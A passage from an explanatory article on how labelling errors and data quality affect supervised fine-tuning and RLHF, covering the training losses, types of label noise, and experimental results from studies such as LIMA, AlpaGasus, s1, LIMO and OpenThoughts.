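# Data quality in supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, and how labelling errors affect each

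## What data do supervised fine-tuning and RLHF learn from?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) are the two standard ways of using human judgement to turn a raw language model into an assistant. SFT learns from demonstrations, each a prompt with an example answer that the model learns to reproduce. RLHF learns from preference pairs, each a prompt with two answers and a label recording which is better. People make mistakes in producing both kinds of data, and many practitioners believe these mistakes harm RLHF more. Testing that belief requires knowing how each method uses its data.

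Both methods start from a pretrained model, which has learned to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text, mostly from the web. This base model continues the text it is given and does not reliably answer questions. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a base model given a question about the capital of France continues with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy.

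### One prompt through the pipeline

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the recipe behind InstructGPT, and most later recipes are variations on it. OpenAI built InstructGPT from the base model GPT-3 with the help of about 40 contractors. One of the paper's sample prompts asks who built the Statue of Liberty. We will use that prompt as a running example, with invented answers.

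In the first step a contractor writes a good answer: the sculptor Frédéric Auguste Bartholdi designed the statue, and Gustave Eiffel engineered the iron frame inside it. Training then adjusts the model to make that answer more probable, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ of an answer $T$ tokens long, and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, meaning the language model seen as a probability distribution over answers, with parameters $\theta$. The loss is the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to each token in the contractor's answer, given everything before it. A token given a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one given 0.01 adds 4.6. This is the same loss as in pretraining, except that it usually skips the prompt's tokens, so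 the model learns to write answers and not questions. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for this step and went through them 16 times.

In the second step, the fine-tuned model writes several answers to a prompt, and contractors judge them. Suppose answer A gives the two correct facts in two sentences, while answer B wrongly credits the whole statue to Eiffel in five confident paragraphs. A careful contractor prefers A. The InstructGPT contractors ranked four to nine answers for each of 33,000 prompts, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. Engineers then replace the fine-tuned model's last layer with one that outputs a single number, and train the result to predict the contractors' choices. This is the reward model, $r_\phi$, where $\phi$ stands for its parameters.

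To get from choices to scores one needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which holds that the log-odds of preferring one answer to another equal the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two answers with equal rewards make the choice a coin toss. A gap of 1 means that people pick the better answer 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 means 95%. Fitting the reward model amounts to making the recorded choices as probable as possible, so for a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$ the loss is

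$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c) - r_\phi(x,y_r)\big)$$

The loss falls as the chosen answer's score rises above the rejected one's. It depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding a hundred to the score of every answer to the Statue of Liberty question would not change the loss.

The third step uses no new human labels at all. Ouyang and colleagues took 31,000 further prompts, had the policy write a fresh answer to each, scored the answers with the reward model, and used a reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), to shift the policy towards answers that score well. The core objective is

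$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big(r_\phi(x,y)\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's own answers. The second is the KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving away from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model produced by SFT. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under the policy and its probability under the starting model, taken over answers the policy now writes. With β at 0.1, the penalty for an answer that has become ten times as probable is 0.23 units of reward. A smaller β weakens the penalty, so the optimiser can move the policy further from the starting model to increase reward.

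Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to limit overoptimisation, in which training raises the learned reward so far that true quality falls. The reward model learned from answers that resembled the starting model's, so its scores are less trustworthy for answers that are very different.

A later method skips the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used the fact that the objective above has an exact solution to rewrite the reward in terms of the policy, and the Bradley-Terry loss then becomes a loss on the policy itself:

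$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_c) - s_\theta(x,y_r)\big), \qquad s_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big(\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

This is the reward-model loss, but an answer's score, $s_\theta$, is now β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the starting model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's, and gives more weight to pairs that the policy currently has in the wrong order. Because the loss depends only on the margin between the two scores, both probabilities can fall. Lambert notes that in practice they often do, with the rejected answer's falling further. In its basic form, DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs, much as SFT trains on a fixed set of demonstrations, and the policy writes no new answers during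 training.

### How much one label carries

A demonstration gives the model a target at every token, and demonstrations have grown longer over time. In the InstructGPT data, they averaged 38 tokens for prompts written by contractors and 88 for prompts from customers. Lambert's totals imply about 190 target tokens per example for Alpaca (2023), about 500 for Tülu 3 (2024), and thousands for OpenThoughts 3 (2025), a collection of worked reasoning. An ordinary modern demonstration typically has hundreds. Most of those tokens are easy to predict from their neighbours, so 500 targets amount to far fewer than 500 separate judgements, but together they spell out a complete acceptable answer.

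In a comparison, the person contributes at most one bit of information, the choice between A and B. A model wrote the text of both answers. Nine answers can be ranked in 362,880 ways, so a full ranking holds about 18 bits, even though it yields 36 pairs. Ouyang and colleagues found that this redundancy made the reward model overfit in a single pass when they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, so they had to process all the pairs from each prompt together.

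Some labelling schemes record how strongly a labeller prefers one response, then discard that information before training. Lambert describes early work at the AI company Anthropic in which labellers marked their preference on an eight-point scale, from strongly for A to strongly for B. The reward model was trained only on which response they preferred, so slight and strong preferences were treated the same.

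The single bit does provide evidence about what to avoid, which a demonstration lacks. A preference pair includes the five wrong paragraphs about Eiffel and marks them as the worse option, while SFT never trains on them.

### What counts as a labelling error

An error in a demonstration is anything in the example answer that the developers would not want the model to reproduce, such as a false statement, an ignored instruction or code that does not run. A demonstration can be partly wrong. If the contractor writes a paragraph that is correct except for one date, nearly every target token is still good. A dataset with errors in 10% of its demonstrations might therefore have gibberish for a tenth of its answers, or just one wrong date in each of those answers.

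A comparison label is either right or wrong, and it is wrong if it picks the answer that a careful judge, following the instructions, would have rejected. The standard is relative, so if both answers credit the statue to Eiffel and one is clearer, picking the clearer one is a correct label, even though the model then trains towards a falsehood. Labellers can also disagree without any of them making an error. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, points out that one user may prefer a detailed answer that another finds too long, and that some tasks have no single correct preference. Someone therefore has to decide whose judgement the labels should reflect before any label can be called wrong.

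Errors also differ in where they fall, and this turns out to matter more than almost anything else about them.

**Random errors** fall either way with equal ease. A tired contractor clicks the wrong button. Researchers usually imitate this by swapping the chosen and rejected answers in a random share of pairs, as *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) does. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, put the same idea in a formula. If $p$ is the probability that a sound label would favour the first answer and ε is the error rate, the labels in the dataset favour it with probability

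$$p_\varepsilon = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p)$$

If 95% of sound labels would agree on a pair, an error rate ε of 20% lowers that agreement to 77%. Errors move agreement on every pair towards 50%, and when ε is 50% the labels contain no information. The equivalent in SFT is an occasional mistake in an otherwise sound set of demonstrations.

**Errors on close calls** are wrong labels on pairs whose answers are almost equally good. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that errors in real preference data cluster on such pairs, with more disagreement on complex or ambiguous prompts. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) likewise distinguishes ambiguous preferences from incorrect ones. The Bradley-Terry model already accounts for errors on close calls. At a reward gap of 0.5, it predicts that 38% of choices will go to the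 slightly worse answer. At a gap of 5, it predicts less than 1%, so it doesn't account for a contractor misclicking on such a pair. Two datasets with the same error rate can therefore pose very different problems, depending on which pairs are mislabelled. A wrong label on a close call also does less harm, because the answer it favours is almost as good.

**Systematic errors** are biased in one direction. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists several sources, including a preference for longer answers and for fluent wrong answers over less polished right ones. Lambert adds sycophancy, which means rewarding answers that agree with or flatter the user, and a tendency to judge an answer by its opening. A contractor with these habits might pick answer B about the Statue of Liberty, and would make the same kind of mistake on the next prompt. Collecting more labels from the same contractors would average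 out their misclicks but not these habits. Demonstrations can also contain systematic errors, for instance if every contractor shares a misconception or writes with more confidence than the facts allow.

Published error rates often combine different kinds of labelling error. Wang and colleagues report that noise in real preference datasets usually runs from 20% to 40%. They attribute it to carelessness, lack of professional knowledge and social bias, but model all of it with one constant, ε. This suits careless errors well. Errors from lack of knowledge or social bias should cluster in certain examples or favour certain answers, so experiments that swap labels at random provide little evidence about their effects.

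### Three meanings of "more sensitive"

To call one method more sensitive to labelling errors than another can mean at least three things, and the answers need not agree.

1. *Quality lost per point.* How much worse does the finished model get for each additional percentage point of wrong labels?
2. *Breaking point.* At what error rate does the training stop helping, so that the developers would have done better to leave it out?
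3. *Amplification.* Does a fault appear more often in the trained model's answers than it did in the starting model's answers or in the training data?

Preference training can still help when nearly half the labels are wrong, but its benefit can fall sharply as the error rate rises. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) measured how often the answers of preference-trained models beat those of a baseline. Training still helped with 45% of the labels wrong, close to the 50% at which labels are random and contain nothing to learn. Yet an increase of 10 percentage points in the error rate could cut the win rate by 30 percentage points.

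Amplification needs a separate test because imitation and optimisation have different aims. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people hold. A model should know about the misconception but not assert it in half of its answers. A model that perfectly imitated demonstrations containing the misconception half the time would also assert it half the time. Training a model to maximise a reward need not preserve that proportion. The misconception can almost disappear if it receives a lower reward, or spread to nearly every answer if the reward model scores it higher because it was trained on the judgements of labellers who share it.

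An error rate also does not mean quite the same thing for the two kinds of data. A dataset with half its demonstrations wrong still contains thousands of good answers, but if a random half of the comparisons are swapped, the labels no longer show which answers people preferred. If every comparison is swapped, the model learns the reverse of what people wanted. Comparing SFT and RLHF fairly therefore requires stating what one percentage point of error means for each.

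### The common claim

RLHF is usually said to be more sensitive to labelling errors than SFT because it uses the labels to train a reward model, whereas SFT trains the policy on them directly. The reward model has to generalise from a limited set of comparisons to answers that no person has judged, and the policy then trains on its scores as if they were correct. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* makes the strongest version of this argument. It says that the reward model is the only stand-in for human values in the pipeline, that it memorises erroneous patterns in noisy data, and that optimising the policy amplifies the errors rather than suppressing them. Wang and colleagues also describe noise passing from the labels to the reward model and then into the reinforcement learning phase. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), another textbook, says more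 mildly that a poorly trained reward model can greatly affect what the policy learns. *Elephant in the Room* (2024) describes the reward model as a bridge between human preference and the policy, and considers its quality crucial for that reason.

According to Lambert, preference training often uses noisier data than SFT, as well as a proxy for the true goal. Lambert also argues that training stages after SFT can correct some of the effects of noisy demonstrations, whereas RLHF traditionally came last, so no later stage could correct its errors.

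These arguments concern different meanings of the word. The argument about the reward model is mainly about amplification, while the argument about later repair is about how much a wrong demonstration lowers quality in the end. The first argument is harder to apply to DPO, which has no separate reward model for errors to pass through, although its loss fits an implicit reward model to the same labels.

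## What makes a good dataset for supervised fine-tuning?

A good demonstration should be correct, have a prompt that resembles something users will ask, match the other examples in style, and suit what the model already knows. The number of demonstrations a developer needs depends on all of these qualities. Researchers have argued about that number since 2023, when 1,000 examples were enough to produce a surprisingly capable assistant.

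### LIMA and AlpaGasus

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) created LIMA by fine-tuning Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 demonstrations. They picked 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, wrote 200 themselves, and took 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. Human judges then compared LIMA with other assistants on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time, and at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, 65% of the time. LIMA also beat the same base model fine-tuned on Alpaca, a dataset of 52,000 model-written answers.

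Zhou and colleagues explained this with the superficial alignment hypothesis: a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and fine-tuning only teaches it which format to use with users. Comparing finished assistants can't test this, because they differ in base model, data and training method. Zhou and colleagues therefore also ran smaller experiments on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, varying the quality, diversity and quantity of the data separately and having ChatGPT grade the answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6. Filtering 2,000 Stack Exchange examples for quality raised the average grade by half a point. Training on varied Stack Exchange questions led to higher grades than training on the same number of wikiHow articles, whose prompts are all "how to" questions. Enlarging the filtered set by up to 16 times made no difference to the grades.

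In *AlpaGasus*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) automated data filtering by asking ChatGPT to score the accuracy of each of Alpaca's 52,002 examples from 0 to 5. They kept the 9,229 that scored at least 4.5 and trained a model on them with Alpaca's own script. GPT-4 preferred the new model to Alpaca on all four test sets. Three people also compared the two models' responses to 160 prompts, and their votes gave the new model 63 wins, 64 ties and 33 losses.

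The AlpaGasus results support a narrower claim than the "less is more" in LIMA's title. Adding 43,000 weaker examples to 9,000 good ones made the model worse at following instructions. But training on all 9,000 good examples worked better than training on 3,000 or 6,000 of them, so more data helped as long as its quality held up. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the 7-billion-parameter model trained on the full set scored higher than the one trained on only the good examples, 40.9% to 38.8%.

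Researchers building reasoning models have since adopted LIMA's approach of training on a small, curated dataset, with some success. However, one large series of experiments showed no benefit from filtering answers the way AlpaGasus did.

### Correct answers

LIMA's half-point gain may not come from correctness alone, because the filters removed answers that were short, written in the first person or dependent on other posts, as well as those with few votes. The filtered set was therefore more uniform in style as well as more reliable. The AlpaGasus experiment isolates accuracy better, because ChatGPT graded the answers specifically for accuracy. Chen and colleagues found that a model trained on 9,000 Alpaca examples picked at random did clearly worse than one trained on the same number of highly graded examples.

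Keeping only verified answers did not help when the answers were long worked solutions. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments on data for reasoning models. In each, they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, usually on 31,600 examples, and averaged its scores on eight maths, code and science benchmarks. To test filtering, they had a stronger "teacher" model, DeepSeek-R1, write 63,200 answers, then halved the set using various rules. On maths problems, keeping answers that a GPT model had verified gave an average maths score of 61.4, compared with 64.8 for discarding half at random and 65.6 for discarding nothing.

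In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 problems with solutions by Google's Gemini. They knowingly kept incorrect solutions; an automatic grader judged only 53.6% correct. The model's score on AIME24, a US competition exam with 30 problems, rose from 27% to 50%.

Length probably explains much of the difference. In a short Alpaca answer, one false claim may make up most of the text, whereas a solution of several thousand tokens can end in the wrong number and still contain mostly sound steps. Verification may also remove the hardest problems, because a teacher model gets those wrong most often.

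Some solutions to a problem are much better demonstrations than others. In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected solutions to 500 maths problems and sorted them into five grades by how well they were organised, whether they explained the difficult steps and whether they included checks of the work. Training on the top grade instead of the bottom one raised scores on two competition-maths tests, by about 15 points on AIME24 and 12 on MATH500. The bottom grade consisted mostly of bare lists of steps, so the top solutions were probably much longer too. In the survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026) warn that length, structure and choice of teacher tend to change together in comparisons like this, and that many conclusions in the field are only correlations.

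### Diverse prompts

Zhou and colleagues concede that Stack Exchange and wikiHow may differ in more than the variety of their questions. Muennighoff and colleagues ran a tighter test, because all their training sets came from one pool of 59,000 problems. To build their preferred set of 1,000, they removed badly formatted problems and those that either of two Qwen models could already solve, then sampled across 50 subject areas, favouring problems with long solutions. They compared it with sets that used fewer criteria (scores are percentages of problems solved):

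| Training set | AIME24 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 at random | 36.7 | 90.6 | 52.0 |
| 1,000 spread evenly over subjects | 26.7 | 91.2 | 54.6 |
| 1,000 chosen for quality, difficulty and diversity | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| All 59,000 | 53.3 | 92.8 | 58.1 |

Selecting examples to cover a range of subjects, without considering difficulty, gave the worst AIME24 score, with 8 of 30 problems solved, compared with 15 for the preferred set. Because the test has so few problems, the size of this gap is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 10 to 40 percentage points. On the other two tests, the difference between these two sets could be due to chance.

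Guha and colleagues found that mixing questions from many sources lowered scores. They ranked sources by how well each worked alone, then trained on the best one, two, four, eight or sixteen. For code questions, the best two sources gave an average score of 41.3 and the best sixteen gave 36.4. Each added source ranked below the ones before it, so quality fell as diversity rose, and the result doesn't show that diversity is harmful in itself. They also found that generating up to 16 different answers to each question with the teacher model worked about as well as finding new questions.

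These findings are consistent if a dataset needs to cover what users will ask and little else. LIMA's test prompts included requests for parenting advice, recipes and stand-up comedy, and training only on "how to" questions prepares a model poorly for them. The OpenThoughts benchmarks contain only maths, code and science problems, which a few good sources can cover.

### Consistent style

There is less evidence on style. Zhou and colleagues wanted all 1,000 answers to sound like the same helpful assistant, and many of the answers they wrote themselves acknowledge the question before answering it. They mention that this uniform format worked better in preliminary experiments, and guess that it leads the model to reason before answering.

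LIMA shows how quickly a model can learn a form of response. The model's original training set contained no conversations, and in live chats 45% of its replies were excellent, with 15 failures in 42 turns. Adding 30 example conversations raised the excellent share to 76% and cut failures to one in 46 turns. In another test, as few as six examples determined whether the model could produce text with a complex structure. A model presumably learns bad habits just as easily, so 30 demonstrations with the same flaw could do more harm than 30 with unrelated errors.

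### Fit to the model

A demonstration can be true and clear but still unsuitable for a particular model. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, using factual questions about places. They measured how often each base model completed each fact correctly across many differently worded prompts, and sorted the facts into five levels, from "never" to "more than three quarters of the time". They then fine-tuned the models on facts from one level at a time.

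A true statement can be a worse training example if the model doesn't know the fact than if it partly knows it. With 1,920 examples, LLaMA-3-8B did best after training on facts it had previously completed correctly between a quarter and half of the time, averaging 57.5% on test questions from all five levels of familiarity. Training on facts it had never completed correctly lowered the average to 45.5%. It also reduced accuracy on moderately familiar questions, to 55% where 76% was possible.

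Fit matters for reasoning too, where the best teacher is often not the strongest model. Guha and colleagues got an average maths score of 71.6 with QwQ-32B as the teacher and 64.8 with DeepSeek-R1, although R1 is the stronger model on several benchmarks, in one case by 23 points. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares solutions from a larger model, Qwen3-14B, with solutions from a copy of the student that had already been trained with reinforcement learning. Both sources improved the student's maths by similar amounts. On reasoning tasks outside maths, the copy's solutions worked better, and a mixture with 30% from the larger model worked better still. Yu and colleagues cite a similar result, in which solutions paraphrased by a model, some with errors, did better than solutions written by people.

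One possible reason is that the SFT loss is largest on the tokens to which the model assigns the lowest probability. Answers written in an unfamiliar style therefore change the model's parameters more, whether or not the unfamiliar parts are useful.

### How many examples?

Several recent experiments seem to favour very small datasets. In the study of factual questions, accuracy rose as the number of examples went from 60 to 240, then fell, however familiar the facts were. By 1,920 examples, LLaMA-3-8B had lost as much as 13.7 points. Ye, Yang and colleagues could also undo up to 90% of the parameter changes without hurting the model, and doing so sometimes improved it by more than 10 points, so most of the changes made by fine-tuning had not improved the model's knowledge.

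Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *STORM-BORN*, generated 2,000 mathematical derivations from research papers and had mathematicians select the best and hardest 100. They then fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B on sets of different sizes and tested it on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The model solved 8.0% of the problems before fine-tuning, 8.8% after training on 100 examples, 8.1% after 500, 6.7% after 2,000 and 5.2% after training on a larger uncurated set. This is weak evidence about quantity, because they relaxed the selection criteria to make the larger sets, so quality fell as size rose. The gain from 100 examples was also small, at about 11 extra problems out of 1,319. On the harder MATH benchmark, with four worked examples in the prompt, the uncurated set gave the best result.

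LIMO provides stronger evidence. Ye, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 817 problems and raised its AIME24 score from 16.5% to 57.1%. The same model scored 50.2% when trained on an early OpenThoughts set of 114,000 examples, and only 6.5% when trained on 100,000 examples from NuminaMath, a general collection of maths problems. Selecting the 817 problems took a great deal of work, since the team started with tens of millions and used strong reasoning models to find the ones that even those models often failed. In the s1 experiment, the model trained on the whole pool of 59,000 examples solved one more AIME24 problem than the model trained on the chosen 1,000. The extra data did no harm there, but training took 394 GPU-hours instead of 7.

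By contrast, Guha and colleagues found that scores climbed steadily as they increased the number of examples from 316 to 31,600, and they then expanded the dataset to 1.2 million. Their final 7-billion-parameter model solved 53% of the 2025 AIME, 15 percentage points more than DeepSeek's model of the same size. The same base model did worse when they trained it on the LIMO data or a later version of the s1 data than when they trained it on their own.

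Hou and colleagues challenged the common view that SFT memorises its examples while reinforcement learning teaches skills that carry over to other tasks. They studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer and no human preferences are involved. They noted that earlier comparisons gave the two methods very different amounts of data. In their own RLVR run, the model wrote eight answers to each maths problem, while standard SFT would use one. They therefore built increasingly large SFT sets to match. The first had about 10,000 examples, one correct answer for each problem solved during RLVR. The second had about 39,000, as many correct answers as RLVR had produced, and the model trained on it came close to the RLVR model on reasoning tasks outside maths. The third had about 138,000, including 98,000 wrong answers, and training on it closed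 the remaining gap. A model trained on a set of that size with 10% of its answers from Qwen3-14B beat the RLVR model.

They attribute this to large sets containing rare solution methods. They had a model label the methods in the training answers and found 138, most of them uncommon. Larger sets covered more of these methods, and models trained on them used the uncommon ones more often and more successfully on tasks outside maths. This diversity comes from answering the same questions many times, so counting prompts wouldn't measure it.

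The experiment shows that SFT can pass on what reinforcement learning found, but not whether SFT could have achieved the same result alone, because the other 90% of the winning mixture came from a model that had already been through RLVR. Answer format may also explain some of the original gap. With about 15,000 examples from Qwen3-14B, the fine-tuned model scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question. Guessing would score about 10%, so the model was probably failing to answer in the expected form.

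### Drawing out abilities and teaching new ones

A few examples are enough when the model can already do the task and only needs to learn when and how to do it. The clearest test is in LIMO, where Ye, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned two models of the same size and architecture on the same 817 problems. Qwen2.5-32B reached 57.1% on AIME24, while the older Qwen1.5-32B, which had weaker pretraining in maths and code, reached 10.0%.

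The STORM-BORN results support the same point. Fine-tuning on 100 derivations raised LLaMA3-8B's score on GSM8K from 15% to 43%, but the model could already do the maths. With eight worked examples in the prompt, it scored 50% before any fine-tuning and 45% afterwards. The derivations mostly had the same effect as examples in a prompt. This suggests a simple check for developers. If a base model does well with a few examples in its prompt, a small dataset will probably be enough.

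This reading would also explain LIMA's plateau and the peak at 240 factual questions. The factual test required answers of a few words, about facts that either had or hadn't appeared in the model's pretraining data. A couple of hundred examples can teach the model to answer briefly, and after that it has little left to learn except the particular facts in the training set.

More demonstrations are a poor way to teach a model facts it lacks, since training on unknown facts damaged recall of known ones. They do seem to help a model learn skills it lacks, at least in the 7-billion-parameter models that Guha and colleagues and Hou and colleagues trained. A small model with gaps in its mathematics has more to learn than a 32-billion-parameter one and needs to see more ways of solving a problem.

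Researchers disagree about whether SFT ever adds an ability that pretraining did not supply. Yu and colleagues describe one experiment in which ten examples with corrupted content still improved reasoning substantially, which suggests that the model had copied only their form. They also describe studies that gave models many attempts at each problem and found that fine-tuned models could solve problems the base model never solved, which is hard to explain as a change of format.

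### How developers measure quality

In the survey *Data Optimization for LLMs*, Wu (2026) notes that researchers have no agreed definition of data quality, and that some include diversity in it while others treat it separately. In practice, developers rely on a few measures, each of which misses some aspect of quality.

Human review is the most trusted way to check a dataset and the slowest, but it is less thorough than it sounds. The mathematicians who checked STORM-BORN spent about 15 minutes on each paper, which yielded about 30 questions and answers, so each derivation got about half a minute. Chen and colleagues point out that strong models write wrong answers eloquently enough for people to miss the errors.

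Model grading can cover 52,000 examples cheaply, but a grader has trouble catching errors it would make too. Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 gave full marks to flawed derivations. A grader may also favour the same qualities as the model that later judges the result. AlpaGasus used one OpenAI model to select the data and another to judge the outcome, so its human study matters more than its small size suggests.

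Perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a model, takes less computation. Discarding high-perplexity text removes garbled examples, but it also removes rare dialects and specialist knowledge. This is one way that strict quality filtering reduces diversity, as Wu warns. Perplexity is also a poor guide to the quality of the finished model. While training LIMA, Zhou and colleagues saw perplexity on held-out answers rise as the model's own answers improved.

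For diversity, developers count clusters of similar examples, average the distances between pairs, or compute the Vendi score. To get this score, one builds a table of the similarities between all $n$ examples, divides it by $n$, and takes its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$:

$$\text{Vendi score} = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

The result is an effective number of distinct examples. A thousand copies of one demonstration score 1, and a thousand demonstrations with nothing in common score 1,000. A thousand unrelated strings of gibberish would also score close to 1,000, because the formula doesn't measure whether an example is correct or useful. The score also depends on how similarity is defined. If it is based on topic, two solutions to the same geometry problem look almost identical even when they use different methods, even though Hou and colleagues found that this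 kind of variety helped.

The most direct way to measure a dataset's quality is to train a model on it and test the model, as Guha and colleagues did more than 1,000 times. This takes more compute than calculating any statistic, and the result holds only for the model and tests used. For example, training on the filtered Alpaca data gave better results than training on the full set for instruction-following prompts, but worse results on MMLU.

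## What happens when the demonstrations are wrong?

To a first approximation, a model trained on flawed demonstrations reproduces their mistakes at the same rate. In experiments, the damage is sometimes much smaller and sometimes larger, depending mainly on whether the mistakes follow a pattern.

### The baseline

Suppose the training data contain every prompt many times over, and let $p(y \mid x)$ be the share of demonstrations for prompt $x$ that give the answer $y$. The average SFT loss on that prompt is

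$$-\sum_{y} p(y \mid x)\,\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \;=\; H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

The entropy $H(p)$ measures how varied the demonstrated answers are, and training can't change it. The KL divergence is zero only when the policy gives every answer the same probability as the data do. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, SFT therefore reproduces the mixture it is shown. If a share ε of the answers are bad, then

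$$p = (1-\varepsilon)\,p_{\text{good}} + \varepsilon\,p_{\text{bad}}$$

and the trained model samples a bad answer with probability ε. Each percentage point of bad demonstrations costs one percentage point of good answers, with no amplification.

Developers can also have a model give its likeliest answer, or sample at a low temperature τ, which raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. The effect depends on how the errors are spread. Take a set of short factual questions, such as who designed the Statue of Liberty, with 10% of the demonstrations wrong. The wrong answers to each question might name 20 different people equally often, or always the same person. Alternatively, the contractors might share a misconception about one type of question that makes up an eighth of the data, get 80% of those wrong in the same way, and answer everything else correctly.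 The model's error rates would be:

| Wrong demonstrations (10% in each case) | Sampling | Temperature 0.5 | Likeliest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 different wrong names per question | 10% | 0.06% | 0% |
| The same wrong name each time | 10% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Concentrated in one type of question | 10% | 11.8% | 12.5% |

In the first two cases, the right name is still the most common answer, so choosing the most likely answer removes the errors. In the third, the wrong answer is in the majority for one type of question, so the model gives it every time. If each question has two possible answers, and slightly more than half the answers are wrong on slightly less than a fifth of the questions, the error rate could rise to just under 20%.

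*Transcendence* (2024) proves a related result by treating low-temperature sampling as a majority vote among the people who supplied the data. The vote can make a model better than the best of them, which is one way that students outperform weak supervisors. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) adds the condition that the contributors' errors must be uncorrelated. Experiments in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) agree with this. When the training data contradicted themselves, models of every size tested failed to filter out falsehoods that followed a single coherent rule. Falsehoods persisted when they were consistent or predictable.

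Real datasets rarely repeat a prompt, so a model has to learn from the answers to similar prompts. Whether an error is in the minority therefore depends on which prompts the model treats as similar.

### GPT-4o with 10% to 90% wrong answers

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, varied the share of wrong answers directly. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples about code, finance, health or law, and had a language model grade the answers to 100 new questions in each field. These are the numbers of answers graded poor or dangerous, out of about 100, after training on obviously wrong examples:

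| Share of wrong examples | Code | Finance | Health | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 50% | 10 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| 75% | 29 | 57 | 55 | 41 |
| 90% | 49 | 84 | 75 | 90 |

The results don't support the researchers' warning, in their abstract and conclusion, that even 10% wrong data causes a dramatic drop in performance. In their results section, they call the effect of 10% to 25% wrong data insignificant. The damage stays below the one-for-one baseline until most of the training answers are wrong, then climbs steeply, as expected of a model tested at temperature 0, which always picks the likeliest token. Subtly wrong examples did less harm in most cases. With 75% of the legal examples subtly wrong, only 10 answers were poor or dangerous.

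The number of answers graded excellent did fall sharply at 10% wrong data, from 89 to 16 in finance and from 78 to 9 in law. But the numbers were similar at 50% wrong data (17 and 6), so the wrong answers probably weren't the cause. Fine-tuning may have taught GPT-4o to write in the plainer style of the examples. A model fine-tuned on entirely correct data would settle this, but the researchers did not train one. The point they plot as "100% correct" is GPT-4o without fine-tuning.

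The advice to avoid unnecessary fine-tuning is therefore reasonable for this data and this model, which was already close to perfect on the test. The figures don't support 10% as a danger threshold for wrong answers, but they don't prove that 10% is safe either. A model that gives dangerous advice 1% of the time has a better than one-in-three chance of giving none in 100 answers.

### Slips and errors that carry forward

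The position of an error in a long worked solution also matters. Havrilla and Iyer (2024), in *Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data*, fine-tuned Pythia-410m, a small open model, on 20,000 calculations that a program had written out step by step. They added errors in two ways. "Static" noise altered digits after the program had finished, so each error left the other steps unchanged. "Dynamic" noise altered numbers while it was running, so later steps used the wrong values.

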